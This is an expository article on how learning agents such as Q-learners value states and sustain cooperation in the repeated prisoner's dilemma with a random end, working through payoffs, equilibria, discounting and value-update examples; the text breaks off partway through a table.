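# How learning agents value states and sustain cooperation in repeated games with an unknown end

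## The repeated game and the two ways of valuing a move

In a repeated game, the same players face the same strategic situation round after round and remember what happened in earlier rounds. Game theorists use repeated games to explain cooperation that no contract enforces, because someone who will deal with the same partner tomorrow has an extra reason to behave well today. The players may be people, firms, or learning programs that start out knowing nothing about the game and adjust their play to the payoffs they collect. Current interest in such programs comes partly from pricing software. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, describe the worry that sellers' algorithms may come to hold prices above the competitive level, a form of cooperation among sellers that costs their customers money.

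Whether a learning program cooperates depends on how it values each move, and above all on whether that value includes future rounds.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The stage game (the one-round game that the players repeat) is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. Two players each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the player's own payoff comes first.

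| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **Player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation T = 50, the reward R = 40, the punishment P = 25 and the sucker's payoff S = 12. The numbers come from a laboratory experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, where R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the session. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, used the same payoffs to compare people with learning algorithms.

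In a single round, if the partner cooperates, defecting yields 50 and cooperating yields 40. If the partner defects, defecting yields 25 and cooperating yields 12. Defection is better by 10 or 13 whatever the partner does, so game theorists say it dominates. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 25 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 40 each. Taking turns exploiting one another also yields less than mutual cooperation, since 50 and 12 average only 31.

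### What repetition adds

If the game is repeated a known number of times, players who reason it through still defect in every round. The last round is a one-round game, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

An unknown end blocks this argument. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions, a computer decided at random after each round whether another would follow. The chance of another round is the continuation probability, δ, which is 0.75 in the examples here. A complete run of rounds with one partner is a supergame, and at δ = 0.75 it lasts four rounds on average (the actual average in those sessions was 4.42, and the longest ran to 23). However many rounds have been played, a player can expect three more after the current one, so there is no final round to reason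 back from. For a player who cares only about expected points, δ acts as a discount factor, so a point in the next round is worth 0.75 of a point now.

Repetition also lets players react to earlier moves. A history is the full record of both players' moves so far, and a strategy is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy more generally, as a rule that assigns each history a probability of cooperating. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,024 possible histories before the sixth round, and no finite program can store a separate response for every history of every length. Kasberger and colleagues therefore restrict their players' memory to the last few rounds. With a memory of one round, four situations remain, which learning theorists call states: CC, CD, DC and DD. The player's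 own move comes first, so a round that is CD for one player is DC for the other. A rule that picks a definite move in each state can take 16 forms, and two players can combine them in 256 ways.

Six of the sixteen appear below. The first five were known from earlier work. Kasberger and colleagues found the sixth, win-shift-lose-shift, among their learning algorithms and named it.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
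|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all open with cooperation. Tit-for-tat then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects for the rest of the supergame. It needs only one round of memory because it cooperates only in state CC, and a player who has just defected can never return to that state. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (40 or 50) and changes it after a bad one (12 or 25), so it cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. Win-shift-lose-shift cooperates only after mutual defection, so two players who both use it alternate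 between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies an even smaller set of rules, those that depend only on the partner's last move. Two numbers describe a player: the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and the chance after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0) and always defect is (0, 0). Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are not in this set, because what they do after the partner cooperates also depends on the player's own last move.

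### Equilibrium, and why there are so many

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching while the other keeps theirs. This definition is slightly too weak for repeated games because it doesn't constrain what a strategy prescribes after histories that never occur. A pair can therefore be an equilibrium only because of a threat that would be foolish to carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring that neither player can gain by deviating after any history, including those that never occur.

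Tit-for-tat shows the difference. At δ = 0.75, two tit-for-tat players who are cooperating have no reason to stop. But if one defects once by mistake, they take turns retaliating, and each alternates between payoffs of 50 and 12 until the supergame ends. The injured player would do better to keep cooperating. Retaliating gains 10 in the next round (50 instead of 40) but loses 28 in the round after (12 instead of 40), which is played with probability 0.75. So the pair is a Nash equilibrium but fails the stricter test.

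Two players who always defect pass at any δ, since cooperating with a partner who never responds loses 13 points each time and gains nothing. Two grim-trigger players pass if δ is high enough, and so do two win-stay-lose-shift players, who also recover from a mistake by both defecting once and then returning to cooperation. Two unconditional cooperators never pass. Meylahn and Schäfer, drawing on earlier proofs, list always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift as the only possible equilibria between players with one round of memory, and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds the same three for agents that only rarely try a random move. Tit-for-tat is missing because those random moves eventually take the agents through all four states, so a rule has to be the best reply in each of them, which is close to requiring subgame perfection. Win-shift-lose-shift fails even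 without random moves. In the round where both are due to cooperate, either player could defect, collect 50 instead of 40, and face the same future, because mutual defection comes next anyway.

Those are only the equilibria among very simple rules. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists in the 1950s all knew it before anyone had published it. It says that if players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the stage game can generate is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided each player gets more than a hostile partner could hold them down to. In the running game that minimum is 25, so patient players can sustain any feasible pair of averages above 25, including unequal ones. For instance, two players might cooperate in four rounds out of five and let a shared die pick the fifth, in which the same player always defects while the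 other cooperates. The favoured player averages 42 points a round and the other 34.4. The second player, if patient enough, still does better by accepting this arrangement than by deviating from it when deviation leads to mutual defection at 25 from then on.

Dal Bó and Fréchette note that, for these payoffs, players with δ = 0.75 are already patient enough to sustain the whole range of such outcomes. They put the threshold for sustaining mutual cooperation at δ = 0.4, though defection remains an equilibrium above it.

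The theorem therefore allows so many outcomes that it predicts almost nothing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes that reporting that some agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game conveys almost nothing unless we know which equilibrium, and that depends on the agents. He also argues that a reported cooperation rate reflects an agent's memory and discount factor at least as much as its learning rule, since an agent that remembers nothing can sustain only mutual defection in equilibrium. That seems right as a warning about comparing algorithms. But even among agents with the same memory and discount factor, several equilibria remain, and the theory offers no agreed way to pick one.

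### A decision problem, as long as the partner stands still

Garrido-Merchán's monograph translates between the terms of game theory and those of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward. The central object in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that determine the reward for each action in each state and how likely each state is to follow. A repeated game fits this definition easily if the state is the entire history of play, which grows by one entry each round. But the number of states then grows very quickly, and the payoff also depends on a second decision-maker.

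Fixing the partner's strategy removes the second difficulty, and if the strategy is simple, it removes the first as well. For example, if the partner always plays tit-for-tat, the player only needs to know the partner's next move, which copies the player's own last move, so there are two states and two actions. Ordinary single-agent methods solve this problem completely. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, Garrido-Merchán finds that the best reply to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. With the running payoffs and δ = 0.75, the best reply by the same calculation is to cooperate in both states.

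In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play exactly this kind of game against a computer that followed grim trigger, and told them so. This removed the multiple equilibria and any doubt about what the partner would do, so subjects only had to work out how to maximise their points. Across all supergames, only 1 to 3 percent of them behaved perfectly in line with rational choice. Working out the future consequences of a move is evidently hard, at least for people, even when they know the partner's strategy.

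When both players are learning, the partner's strategy changes too. Suppose an agent has learned from experience what defecting is worth against a tit-for-tat partner, but the partner, reacting to those defections, has drifted towards always defecting. The agent's estimates now describe the partner's old strategy, and the agent's own moves helped cause the change. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such an environment non-stationary, and the guarantees that hold for a single learner in a fixed environment no longer apply.

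Theorists handle this in two ways. Some let the agents take turns learning while the partner's strategy stays fixed, which restores the decision problem at every step. Others let both agents learn at once and study the resulting dynamics directly. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) takes the second approach and explicitly contrasts it with the first. Meylahn and Schäfer combine the two. They find the points where two learners' values would stay constant on average, treating each partner as momentarily fixed, and then simulate how actual learners behave around those points.

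### Two valuations of the same move

An agent can judge a move in two ways. Stage-payoff valuation counts the payoff of the current round and stops there. Long-horizon valuation adds what the move is likely to bring in later rounds, which is its continuation value. Reinforcement learning writes the second as a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = payoff this round + δ × (value of the state that follows)

Here s is the current state, a is the move, and the second term is the continuation value. For a learning agent, Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking a in s and then acting on its own estimates. Setting δ to zero reduces long-horizon valuation to stage-payoff valuation.

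Suppose that both players cooperated in the previous round and the partner plays grim trigger. Defecting has the higher stage payoff, 50 points against 40, but cooperating is better over the long horizon. Defecting gains 10 points at once, but every later round then yields 25 points instead of 40. At δ = 0.75 the player can expect three later rounds, so the expected loss is 45 points and cooperating is better by 35.

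The reversal depends on the partner. Against a partner who always defects or always cooperates, the player's present move doesn't affect later rounds, so both valuations recommend defection. Counting future rounds favours cooperation only when the partner's later moves depend on the player's present one, and a learner has to discover from play whether they do.

### Three kinds of agent

Most of the evidence concerns three kinds of agent. A tabular Q-learner keeps a table with one Q-value for each combination of state and move (eight numbers, with one round of memory) and usually plays the move with the higher value. A policy-gradient agent directly adjusts its probabilities of cooperating, in small steps that raise its expected total payoff. A language model reads the rules and previous moves as text and writes its next move. Because it uses text, it can also talk to a human partner between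 rounds, and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies this situation.

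## What each history is worth when the end is unknown

To value a history, an agent must decide how much weight to give rounds that may never take place. A constant chance of stopping makes this easy, because a history's value then depends on how the two players will behave after it, not on when it occurs.

### Why a chance of stopping works like a discount

Suppose two players cooperate in every round and δ is 0.75. The current round is certain to pay 40. The next takes place with probability 0.75, the one after that with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and so on. Weighting each payoff by the chance that its round takes place gives

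40 + 0.75 × 40 + 0.5625 × 40 + … = 40 / (1 − 0.75) = 160.

A player in an endless game who values each round three quarters as much as the one before adds up the same numbers. Replacing 40 with 1 counts rounds instead of points, which gives the expected length, 1/(1 − δ), or four rounds. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) states the general result that the total reward up to a random end equals the discounted reward of a process that never ends. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to an expected lifetime of about T steps, so an agent with a factor of 0.99 plans as if it had about 100 rounds left.

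The identity holds only if the chance of stopping is the same whatever the players do. Suppose the partner always cooperates but may walk away, so that another round follows with probability 0.75 after the player cooperates and only 0.5 after the player defects. Cooperating throughout is still worth 160, while defecting throughout is worth 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100. Cooperating is worth more even though the partner never retaliates, a result that no single discount factor would give.

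The player must also care only about expected points. A quarter of all supergames end after one round, so the 160 is an average over very uneven totals, and someone who dislikes that variation may choose differently. Experimenters therefore have to choose carefully how they pay participants. *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games*, by Sherstyuk and colleagues, shows that paying for every round, or for the last round only, gives a risk-neutral player the same incentives as discounting. Paying for the last round also works for players with other attitudes to risk. Paying for one round picked at random does not work, because it makes the player give too much weight to the present. In the paper's experiments, people seemed to look ahead most when they were paid for every round.

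The size of that tilt also matters for learning agents, because scoring an agent by its average payoff per round creates the same incentive as paying for a random round. Early rounds carry extra weight because they make up a large share of short supergames. At δ = 0.75, the first round has an expected weight of 0.46 in the average and the second has 0.21, so the second counts for less than half as much as the first. If the agent were scored by total points, it would count for three quarters as much. The difference is enough to make defecting in the first round against a win-stay-lose-shift partner profitable under average scoring, although it would be a mistake under total scoring.

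### When an agent brings its own discount

The continuation probability, δ, is part of the game. A learning agent usually also has its own discount factor, γ, which need not equal δ. If the game never stops, only γ discounts future points. If the game stops at random and the agent adds no discount of its own, only δ does. If both are present and the agent counts nothing after the end of the supergame, a point one round ahead is worth γ × δ of a point now.

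For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 in the running game faces a grim-trigger partner after mutual cooperation. Its effective discount factor is 0.375, so it values cooperating at 40/0.625 = 64 and defecting at 50 + 15 = 65, and it defects. Defecting earns 125 points on average, while cooperating would earn 160, so the agent loses an average of 35 points per supergame even though it maximises its objective correctly.

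*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses a related distortion in tasks that end as soon as the agents succeed or fail. An added discount favours early success in these tasks, even when the overall chance of success is unchanged. Setting γ = 1 removes this bias, and the total reward stays finite because every episode ends. Setting γ = 1 also works in the repeated game, because the random end keeps the expected total finite.

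Garrido-Merchán illustrates his warning about reported cooperation rates with an example. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Defecting earns 0.667 points more than cooperating when the discount factor is 0.4, and 1 point less when it is 0.6. An experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has therefore learned nothing about the algorithm, because the threshold explains the difference. The threshold applies to the effective discount factor, so experimenters need to report more than γ when the supergames also stop at random.

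Human experiments face the same problem, because random stopping ties the expected length of the game to the discount factor. In *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2025) compared the standard random-stopping method with three others that separate the two. They did so because, according to the abstract of an earlier version (2013), discounting and random stopping are equivalent in theory but correspond to very different environments in practice.

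### The four histories in numbers

From here on, the only discount is δ = 0.75. The table shows the value of each move after each possible outcome of the previous round, against four partners who each follow a fixed rule. Each cell lists the value of cooperating now, then the value of defecting now, assuming the player makes the best available moves afterwards.

| Last round | Grim-trigger partner | Win-stay-lose-shift partner | Tit-for-tat partner | Partner who always defects |
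|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 160 / 125 | 160 / 158.75 | 160 / 149 | 87 / 100 |
| CD | 87 / 100 | 120.75 / 145 | 160 / 149 | 87 / 100 |
| DC | 87 / 100 | 120.75 / 145 | 132 / 124 | 87 / 100 |
| DD | 87 / 100 | 160 / 158.75 | 132 / 124 | 87 / 100 |

In the grim-trigger column, cooperating after CC earns 40 points now and has a continuation value of 120. Defecting earns 50 now, but the mutual defection that follows has a continuation value of only 0.75 × 100 = 75. After any defection, joining the partner in defecting is worth 100, and cooperating for one round first lowers that by 13 points.

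A win-stay-lose-shift partner punishes defection much less than a grim trigger partner does. If the player defects after CC, the payoffs run 50, 25, 40, 40 and so on, because one round of mutual defection restores cooperation. The total is 158.75, only 1.25 below the value of steady cooperation, so an agent has to estimate both values to within about one percent to choose correctly. Against grim trigger, the gap is 35 points. After a single defection by either side, defecting is worth 145 and cooperating only 120.75, because a player who cooperates is exploited for a round and still has to go through mutual defection before the partner cooperates again.

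The larger number in each cell shows the best reply to that partner. The best reply to grim trigger is C, D, D, D, which is grim trigger itself. Win-stay-lose-shift (C, D, D, C) and always defect are also best replies to themselves. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in all four states, so tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself.

### How much patience each strategy needs

The same comparison can be made for any payoffs. Against grim trigger, cooperation after CC pays if

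R/(1 − δ) > T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ > (T − R)/(T − P). In the running game, this threshold is 10/25 = 0.4. The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the payoff from exploiting the partner minus the payoff each player gets afterwards.

A defection against win-stay-lose-shift changes the payoffs of only two rounds before play returns to steady cooperation. Cooperating is therefore better if R + δR > T + δP, or δ > (T − R)/(R − P). With the running payoffs, this threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. Since δ can't exceed 1, the condition can hold only if the second-round loss of R − P is larger than the first-round gain of T − R, which means T + P < 2R. The running payoffs barely satisfy this, since T + P is 75 and 2R is 80. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions with R = 32, cooperating against win-stay-lose-shift would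 not have been better at any δ, while cooperating against grim trigger would have been better at δ above 0.72.

If an agent has its own discount factor γ, the product γδ must exceed these thresholds. When δ = 0.75, γ must be above 0.53 for grim trigger and above 0.89 for win-stay-lose-shift. An agent with γ = 0.8 could therefore sustain grim trigger, which is harsh, but not win-stay-lose-shift, which is forgiving.

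Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. A tit-for-tat partner copies the player's last move, which was C in both CC and CD, so the partner will cooperate next in either case. Each move therefore has the same value in both states. But tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation after CC and defection after CD, and both prescriptions can be right only if cooperating and defecting have the same value.

They are far from equal here. After a partner's lone defection, punishing starts the endless exchange of retaliation, which is worth (50 + 0.75 × 12)/(1 − 0.5625), or about 134.9, while forgiving is worth 160. (The table has 149 for defecting in this state because there the player punishes once and then accepts the partner's retaliation, which ends the feud.)

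The best reply to tit-for-tat depends on the payoffs, which is why two results seem to disagree. When T + S is smaller than R + P, as in the running example (62 against 65), a patient player should cooperate in every state. When T + S is larger, alternating between defection and cooperation is best for a range of discount factors, which includes 0.6 in Garrido-Merchán's game. He concludes that tit-for-tat needs a higher discount factor than grim trigger to sustain cooperation, two thirds against one half, because it punishes for only one round. That difference disappears with the running example's payoffs, where alternating is less attractive and both strategies can sustain cooperation once the discount factor exceeds 0.4.

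### Solving for all sixteen rules

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, carried out this check for every deterministic rule with one round of memory. In their model, two players take turns finding the best reply to each other's current rule, and the process stops only when the two rules are best replies to each other. Usui and Ueda looked for such pairs in which both players use the same rule.

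Usui and Ueda used the Bellman optimality equation, the standard condition for optimal values in reinforcement learning. In this equation, the value of a move equals the expected payoff this round plus the discounted value of the best move in the next state. With four states and two moves, there are eight such equations. They also include the partner's moves, which depend on the same eight values, so the moves and values have to be solved for together. For each rule they considered, Usui and Ueda assumed that both players follow it, computed the eight values, and checked whether the rule prescribes the higher-valued move in every state.

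Always cooperate fails the check. If both players follow it, cooperating is worth 160 and defecting once is worth 50 + 0.75 × 160 = 170, which contradicts the assumption that cooperating looked better. Nine other rules, including the one that cooperates only after mutual defection, fail for all admissible payoffs and discount factors. Three more, including tit-for-tat, could pass only at the exact payoffs and discount factors that make two values tie. For tit-for-tat, this requires T + S to equal R + P and the discount factor to equal (T − R)/(R − S).

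Three rules are best replies to themselves over a whole range of discount factors: always defect at every value, grim trigger above (T − R)/(T − P), and win-stay-lose-shift above (T − R)/(R − P) provided that T + P < 2R. These are the thresholds derived above, and the running game satisfies all of them at δ = 0.75. Usui and Ueda's result covers only deterministic rules and pairs in which both players use the same rule. They left the other cases for later work.

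They then tested the theory with simulated Q-learners. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, which give the same thresholds as the running game, 0.4 and 0.67. The learner started with all values at zero, moved each estimate a fifth of the way towards every new observation, and made a random move one percent of the time. Against a fixed win-stay-lose-shift partner, the learner adopted win-stay-lose-shift at a discount factor of 0.9 and always defect at 0.2, as the theory predicted.

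Against a fixed grim-trigger partner, the learner learned grim trigger at 0.9, as predicted. At 0.2, it also adopted grim trigger, although the theory predicts always defect because defecting after mutual cooperation (CC) is worth 6.25 and cooperating only 5.25.

Usui and Ueda trace the error to the partner's permanent punishment. After the learner's first defection the partner never cooperates again, so the learner can try defection after CC only once in each run. One update from zero moves the estimate to about 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, far below the true 6.25. The estimate for cooperating after CC is updated in every round until that first defection and climbs towards 5, so the learner wrongly chooses to cooperate.

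To check this explanation, they made the grim-trigger partner take the wrong action one percent of the time. Mutual cooperation could then occur again after a defection, so the learner could try both moves many times. It adopted always defect at a discount factor of 0.2 and grim trigger at 0.9. These results fit the theory, but cooperation alone is not reliable evidence of foresight. Before the errors were added, the learner cooperated at a discount factor far too low to justify it, because it had too little experience of the alternative. The simulations also have a narrower scope than the equations. They show that a learner can find the best reply to a partner who already follows one of these rules, but not how often two learners who both start from zero would end up following such rules.

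### Remembering two rounds

With two rounds of memory, the number of states rises from 4 to 16 and the number of deterministic rules from 16 to 65,536, too many to solve one by one. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, first reduced the number using the principle that if the partner's next move doesn't depend on some detail of the past, the player's best reply doesn't either. When both players use the same rule, this leaves only 2,048 candidates. For example, if both players made the same move in the last round and only one defected in the round before, an equilibrium rule can't make the player's next move depend on which of them defected.

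Ueda then proved that three of the surviving rules can be best replies to themselves. Delayed grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated two rounds ago, and it ignores the most recent round. Delayed win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move two rounds ago. The all-or-none strategy cooperates only if the players' moves matched in each of the last two rounds, so a defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection before cooperation returns. The table compares these rules with the one-round rules at the running payoffs, and steady cooperation is worth 160 in every row.

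| Strategy | Sufficient δ | Value of defecting after steady cooperation, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | above 0.40 | 125 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | above 0.67 | 158.75 |
| Delayed grim trigger | above 0.63 | 150.7 |
| Delayed win-stay-lose-shift | above 0.82 | 161.6 |
| All-or-none | above 0.56 | 150.3 |

The thresholds for the delayed rules are the square roots of the originals. A rule that looks only at the round before last splits the supergame into two separate games, one in the odd rounds and one in the even rounds. Within each, the next round is two steps away, so δ² takes the place of δ. In the running game, δ² = 0.5625, which is above the original threshold for grim trigger (0.4) but below the one for win-stay-lose-shift (0.67), so delayed grim trigger works and delayed win-stay-lose-shift doesn't.

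All-or-none is the most interesting of the three because it forgives and still keeps a large gap between cooperating and defecting. Its second round of punishment widens that gap from 1.25 points to almost 10, which should make it much easier for a learner with noisy estimates to detect.

Ueda also proved that equilibria found with short memory remain equilibria when learners get longer memory. If the partner looks back only one round, older rounds don't affect its next move, so remembering them can't improve the reply. Longer memory therefore adds equilibria without removing any, which makes it harder to predict where two learners will end up. The definition also doesn't specify the opening move, so two players who follow grim trigger's response rule but start with mutual defection will defect forever, even though both are playing best replies.

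### When backward induction returns

All these values assume that the chance of the game ending is the same in every round. Players can be unsure of a game's length in other ways, and in some of those cases the argument for defection applies again.

Suppose the supergame continues with probability 0.75 after each round but always stops after round 50, and both players know this. Fewer than one supergame in a million reaches round 50, but both players would defect there because it would certainly be the last round. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first, just as it does when both players know the exact length. Carroll (1987), in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, modelled games of this kind, finite but of indefinite length, and concluded that cooperative equilibria do not emerge in them. He took this to cast doubt on the significance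 of the cooperative equilibria of endless games.

The argument requires a round by which the game is certain to have ended. A constant stopping chance sets no such round, although every supergame still ends sooner or later. People know that their relationships will end, but they can't name a round by which one must have ended, let alone a round that both sides would name. Even though nobody lives forever, a constant stopping chance is often the better model of such a relationship.

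The bound also undermines cooperation only through each player's reasoning about the other. The best reply to a partner who plays grim trigger through round 50 is to cooperate through round 49 and defect in round 50. A player who expects the partner to work this out will defect in round 49, a partner who expects that will defect in round 48, and so on. Cooperation disappears altogether only if this chain of expectations extends back to round 1. That requires common knowledge of the game's length, meaning that both players know the length, both know that both know it, and so on without limit.

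Abraham Neyman's earlier discussion paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, starts from the puzzle that people often cooperate in repeated dilemmas with a commonly known length, even though every Nash equilibrium of such a game leads to defection in every round. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the length is enough to make cooperation possible. Subgame-perfect equilibria of a finitely repeated game can then come close to any outcome that the folk theorem allows patient players in an endless game, including 40 points each with the running example's payoffs.

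The departure is small in three respects. First, the players always know the length to within a fixed margin. Second, with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to an order of ε times the length, meaning that "both know that both know" holds for that many layers. Third, the deviation of the length from its expected value is exponentially small. The second respect suggests why the unravelling stops. Each step back from the end uses up roughly one of these layers, so if ε is 0.01 and the game has 1,000 rounds, the ten layers support only about ten steps. Neyman's theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium in these games, but it gives no reason to expect players to choose that equilibrium over the others.

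*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2012) describes a laboratory version of this mechanism, in which each of two players received a number. One number was the true length of the game and the other was five rounds too short. A player who receives 20 knows that the game lasts 20 or 25 rounds, and that the partner has received 15 or 25. A partner with 25 would believe that the game lasts 25 or 30 rounds. Both players know that the game is finite and that its end is near, but there is no round that both know to be the last, know each other to know, and so on. Mutual defection throughout and mutual cooperation until the second-last round are both subgame-perfect outcomes. Many subjects cooperated in this way.

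Salmi (2024) studied a related case in which each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when the two deadlines are so strongly correlated that the end is arbitrarily close to common knowledge. Her main example is a business partnership that both partners know will break up.

Sometimes the stopping chance is constant but the players don't know what it is. Every round survived is then evidence that the chance of stopping is low. Suppose δ is either 0.9 or 0.6, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of a second round is 0.75, as in the running game, but after four continuations the chance of another round is about 0.85. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives that when the uncertainty about the stopping rate follows a gamma distribution, a common model, the right discount is hyperbolic, falling steeply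 over the near future and more slowly later on. A history such as CC is worth more in round 10 than in round 2, so an agent that records only the last pair of moves can't represent its value correctly.

People play differently when the end is random than when it is fixed. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared dilemmas with random continuation to control sessions of fixed length. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play, and its effect closely followed theoretical predictions.

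Whether a simple learning agent can plan for a known end depends on whether its state includes the round number. Against a grim-trigger partner over exactly ten rounds, the best plan is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, for 410 points. A tabular Q-learner that sees only the last pair of moves can't follow this plan, because CC before round 10 looks the same to it as CC before round 2. If it opens with cooperation, it can keep cooperating after CC and collect 400, or defect after CC and collect 290. A known end gives such an agent no reason to defect early, because it can't tell when the end is near.

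## How a learner builds its values from play

The values in the previous section came from equations that require knowing the partner's rule. A Q-learner doesn't know that rule at the start, so it fills in a table of eight numbers and corrects them using the payoffs it collects as it plays. Two learners in the same game with the same discount can end up cooperating or defecting, depending on those corrections.

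### One entry at a time

In each round the learner observes the last pair of moves, its own new move, its payoff, and the new pair of moves. It doesn't see the partner's table. It then changes one entry, the one for the state it was in and the move it made:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest value in the next state]

The bracketed term is the target, a new estimate based on this round. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target. The other seven entries do not change.

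Suppose the table's value for defecting after mutual cooperation is 160 and the learning rate is 0.15. The learner defects against a cooperating partner, receives 50, and arrives in state DC, where its best entry is 100. The target is 50 + 0.75 × 100 = 125, and the new entry is 0.85 × 160 + 0.15 × 125 = 154.75. By this evidence the old value was 35 points too high, but one update removes only 5.25 of them. The target also depends on the entry for DC, so part of any error in that 100 passes into the new value.

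Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) explain in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that a small learning rate gives past experience more weight. This makes the learner slower to correct mistakes, but also less likely to overreact to one odd round.

The discount factor also affects the speed of learning. When two players defect round after round, the target for the value of defecting after DD includes that value itself, multiplied by δ, so each update removes only a fraction α × (1 − δ) of the error. With α = 0.15, halving the error takes about 18 rounds at δ = 0.75 and about 460 at δ = 0.99. In *Q-Learning to Cooperate*, a preliminary report, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) found that cooperation between Q-learners rose with the discount factor up to about 0.95 and then fell. They suspected that slower learning caused the fall, but didn't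 test this.

The learner gains experience of different moves by exploring. Under the usual rule, ε-greedy, it makes a random move with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the move with the highest value. Calvano and colleagues started with entirely random play and let ε shrink towards zero, while Meylahn and Schäfer kept it constant. Another rule, Boltzmann exploration, makes a move more likely the higher its value, so the learner tries slightly worse moves more often than much worse ones.

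### Where the estimates go wrong

The partner's strategy changes while the learner is still estimating values. An estimate of 160 for defecting after mutual cooperation (CC) would be nearly right against a win-stay-lose-shift partner, where the correct value is 158.75, but too high if that partner has since switched to grim trigger, where it is 125. If the table gives 150 for cooperating after CC, the learner needs to defect after CC three times before it ranks the two moves correctly. Against grim trigger, the first defection ends mutual cooperation, perhaps for a long time.

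For one run, Calvano and colleagues plotted the difference between the values of defecting and cooperating after both players had cooperated (CC). The difference changed sign many times before it settled. They treated learning as finished once neither player's preferred moves had changed for 25,000 rounds, and runs took 150,000 to 200,000 rounds on average to reach that point. All their runs settled, although they knew of no theorem guaranteeing this for two learners.

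Some entries also become outdated because the learner rarely visits them. If two win-stay-lose-shift players move at random one percent of the time, half of those random moves match the usual move, so each player defects after CC only about once in 200 rounds. Reducing a 35-point error in the entry for defecting after CC to less than one point takes 22 updates, or about 4,400 rounds, and the partner may have changed its behaviour several times by then.

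The starting values determine what the learner tries first. Calvano and colleagues used two rules for setting them. One assumes that the partner always defects, which in the running game gives 48 for cooperating and 100 for defecting in every state. The other assumes that the partner moves at random, which gives 104 for cooperating and 150 for defecting. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the second rule for its tabular pricing agents. Both rules make defection the first choice in every state, but they can lead to different play.

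### A proven path out of mutual defection

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can move from always defect to win-stay-lose-shift. Their proof concerns self-play, in which both players use the same table to choose their moves. In the simplest case, the players do not explore, defection starts with the higher value in every state, and play begins after mutual defection. Both players then always make the same move, so only the states CC and DD occur, and only the table's four entries for those states matter.

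The proof requires that win-stay-lose-shift be an equilibrium, as it is in the running game. It also requires optimistic starting values, higher than mutual defection can justify. With the running payoffs, the conditions work out as follows:

- The value of cooperating after DD lies between 100 and 125.7.
- The value of cooperating after CC lies between 125.7 and 160, and above the value of defecting after DD.

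The table follows one set of starting values that meets these conditions, with a learning rate of 0.15.

| Entry | Start | After 19 rounds | After 25 rounds |
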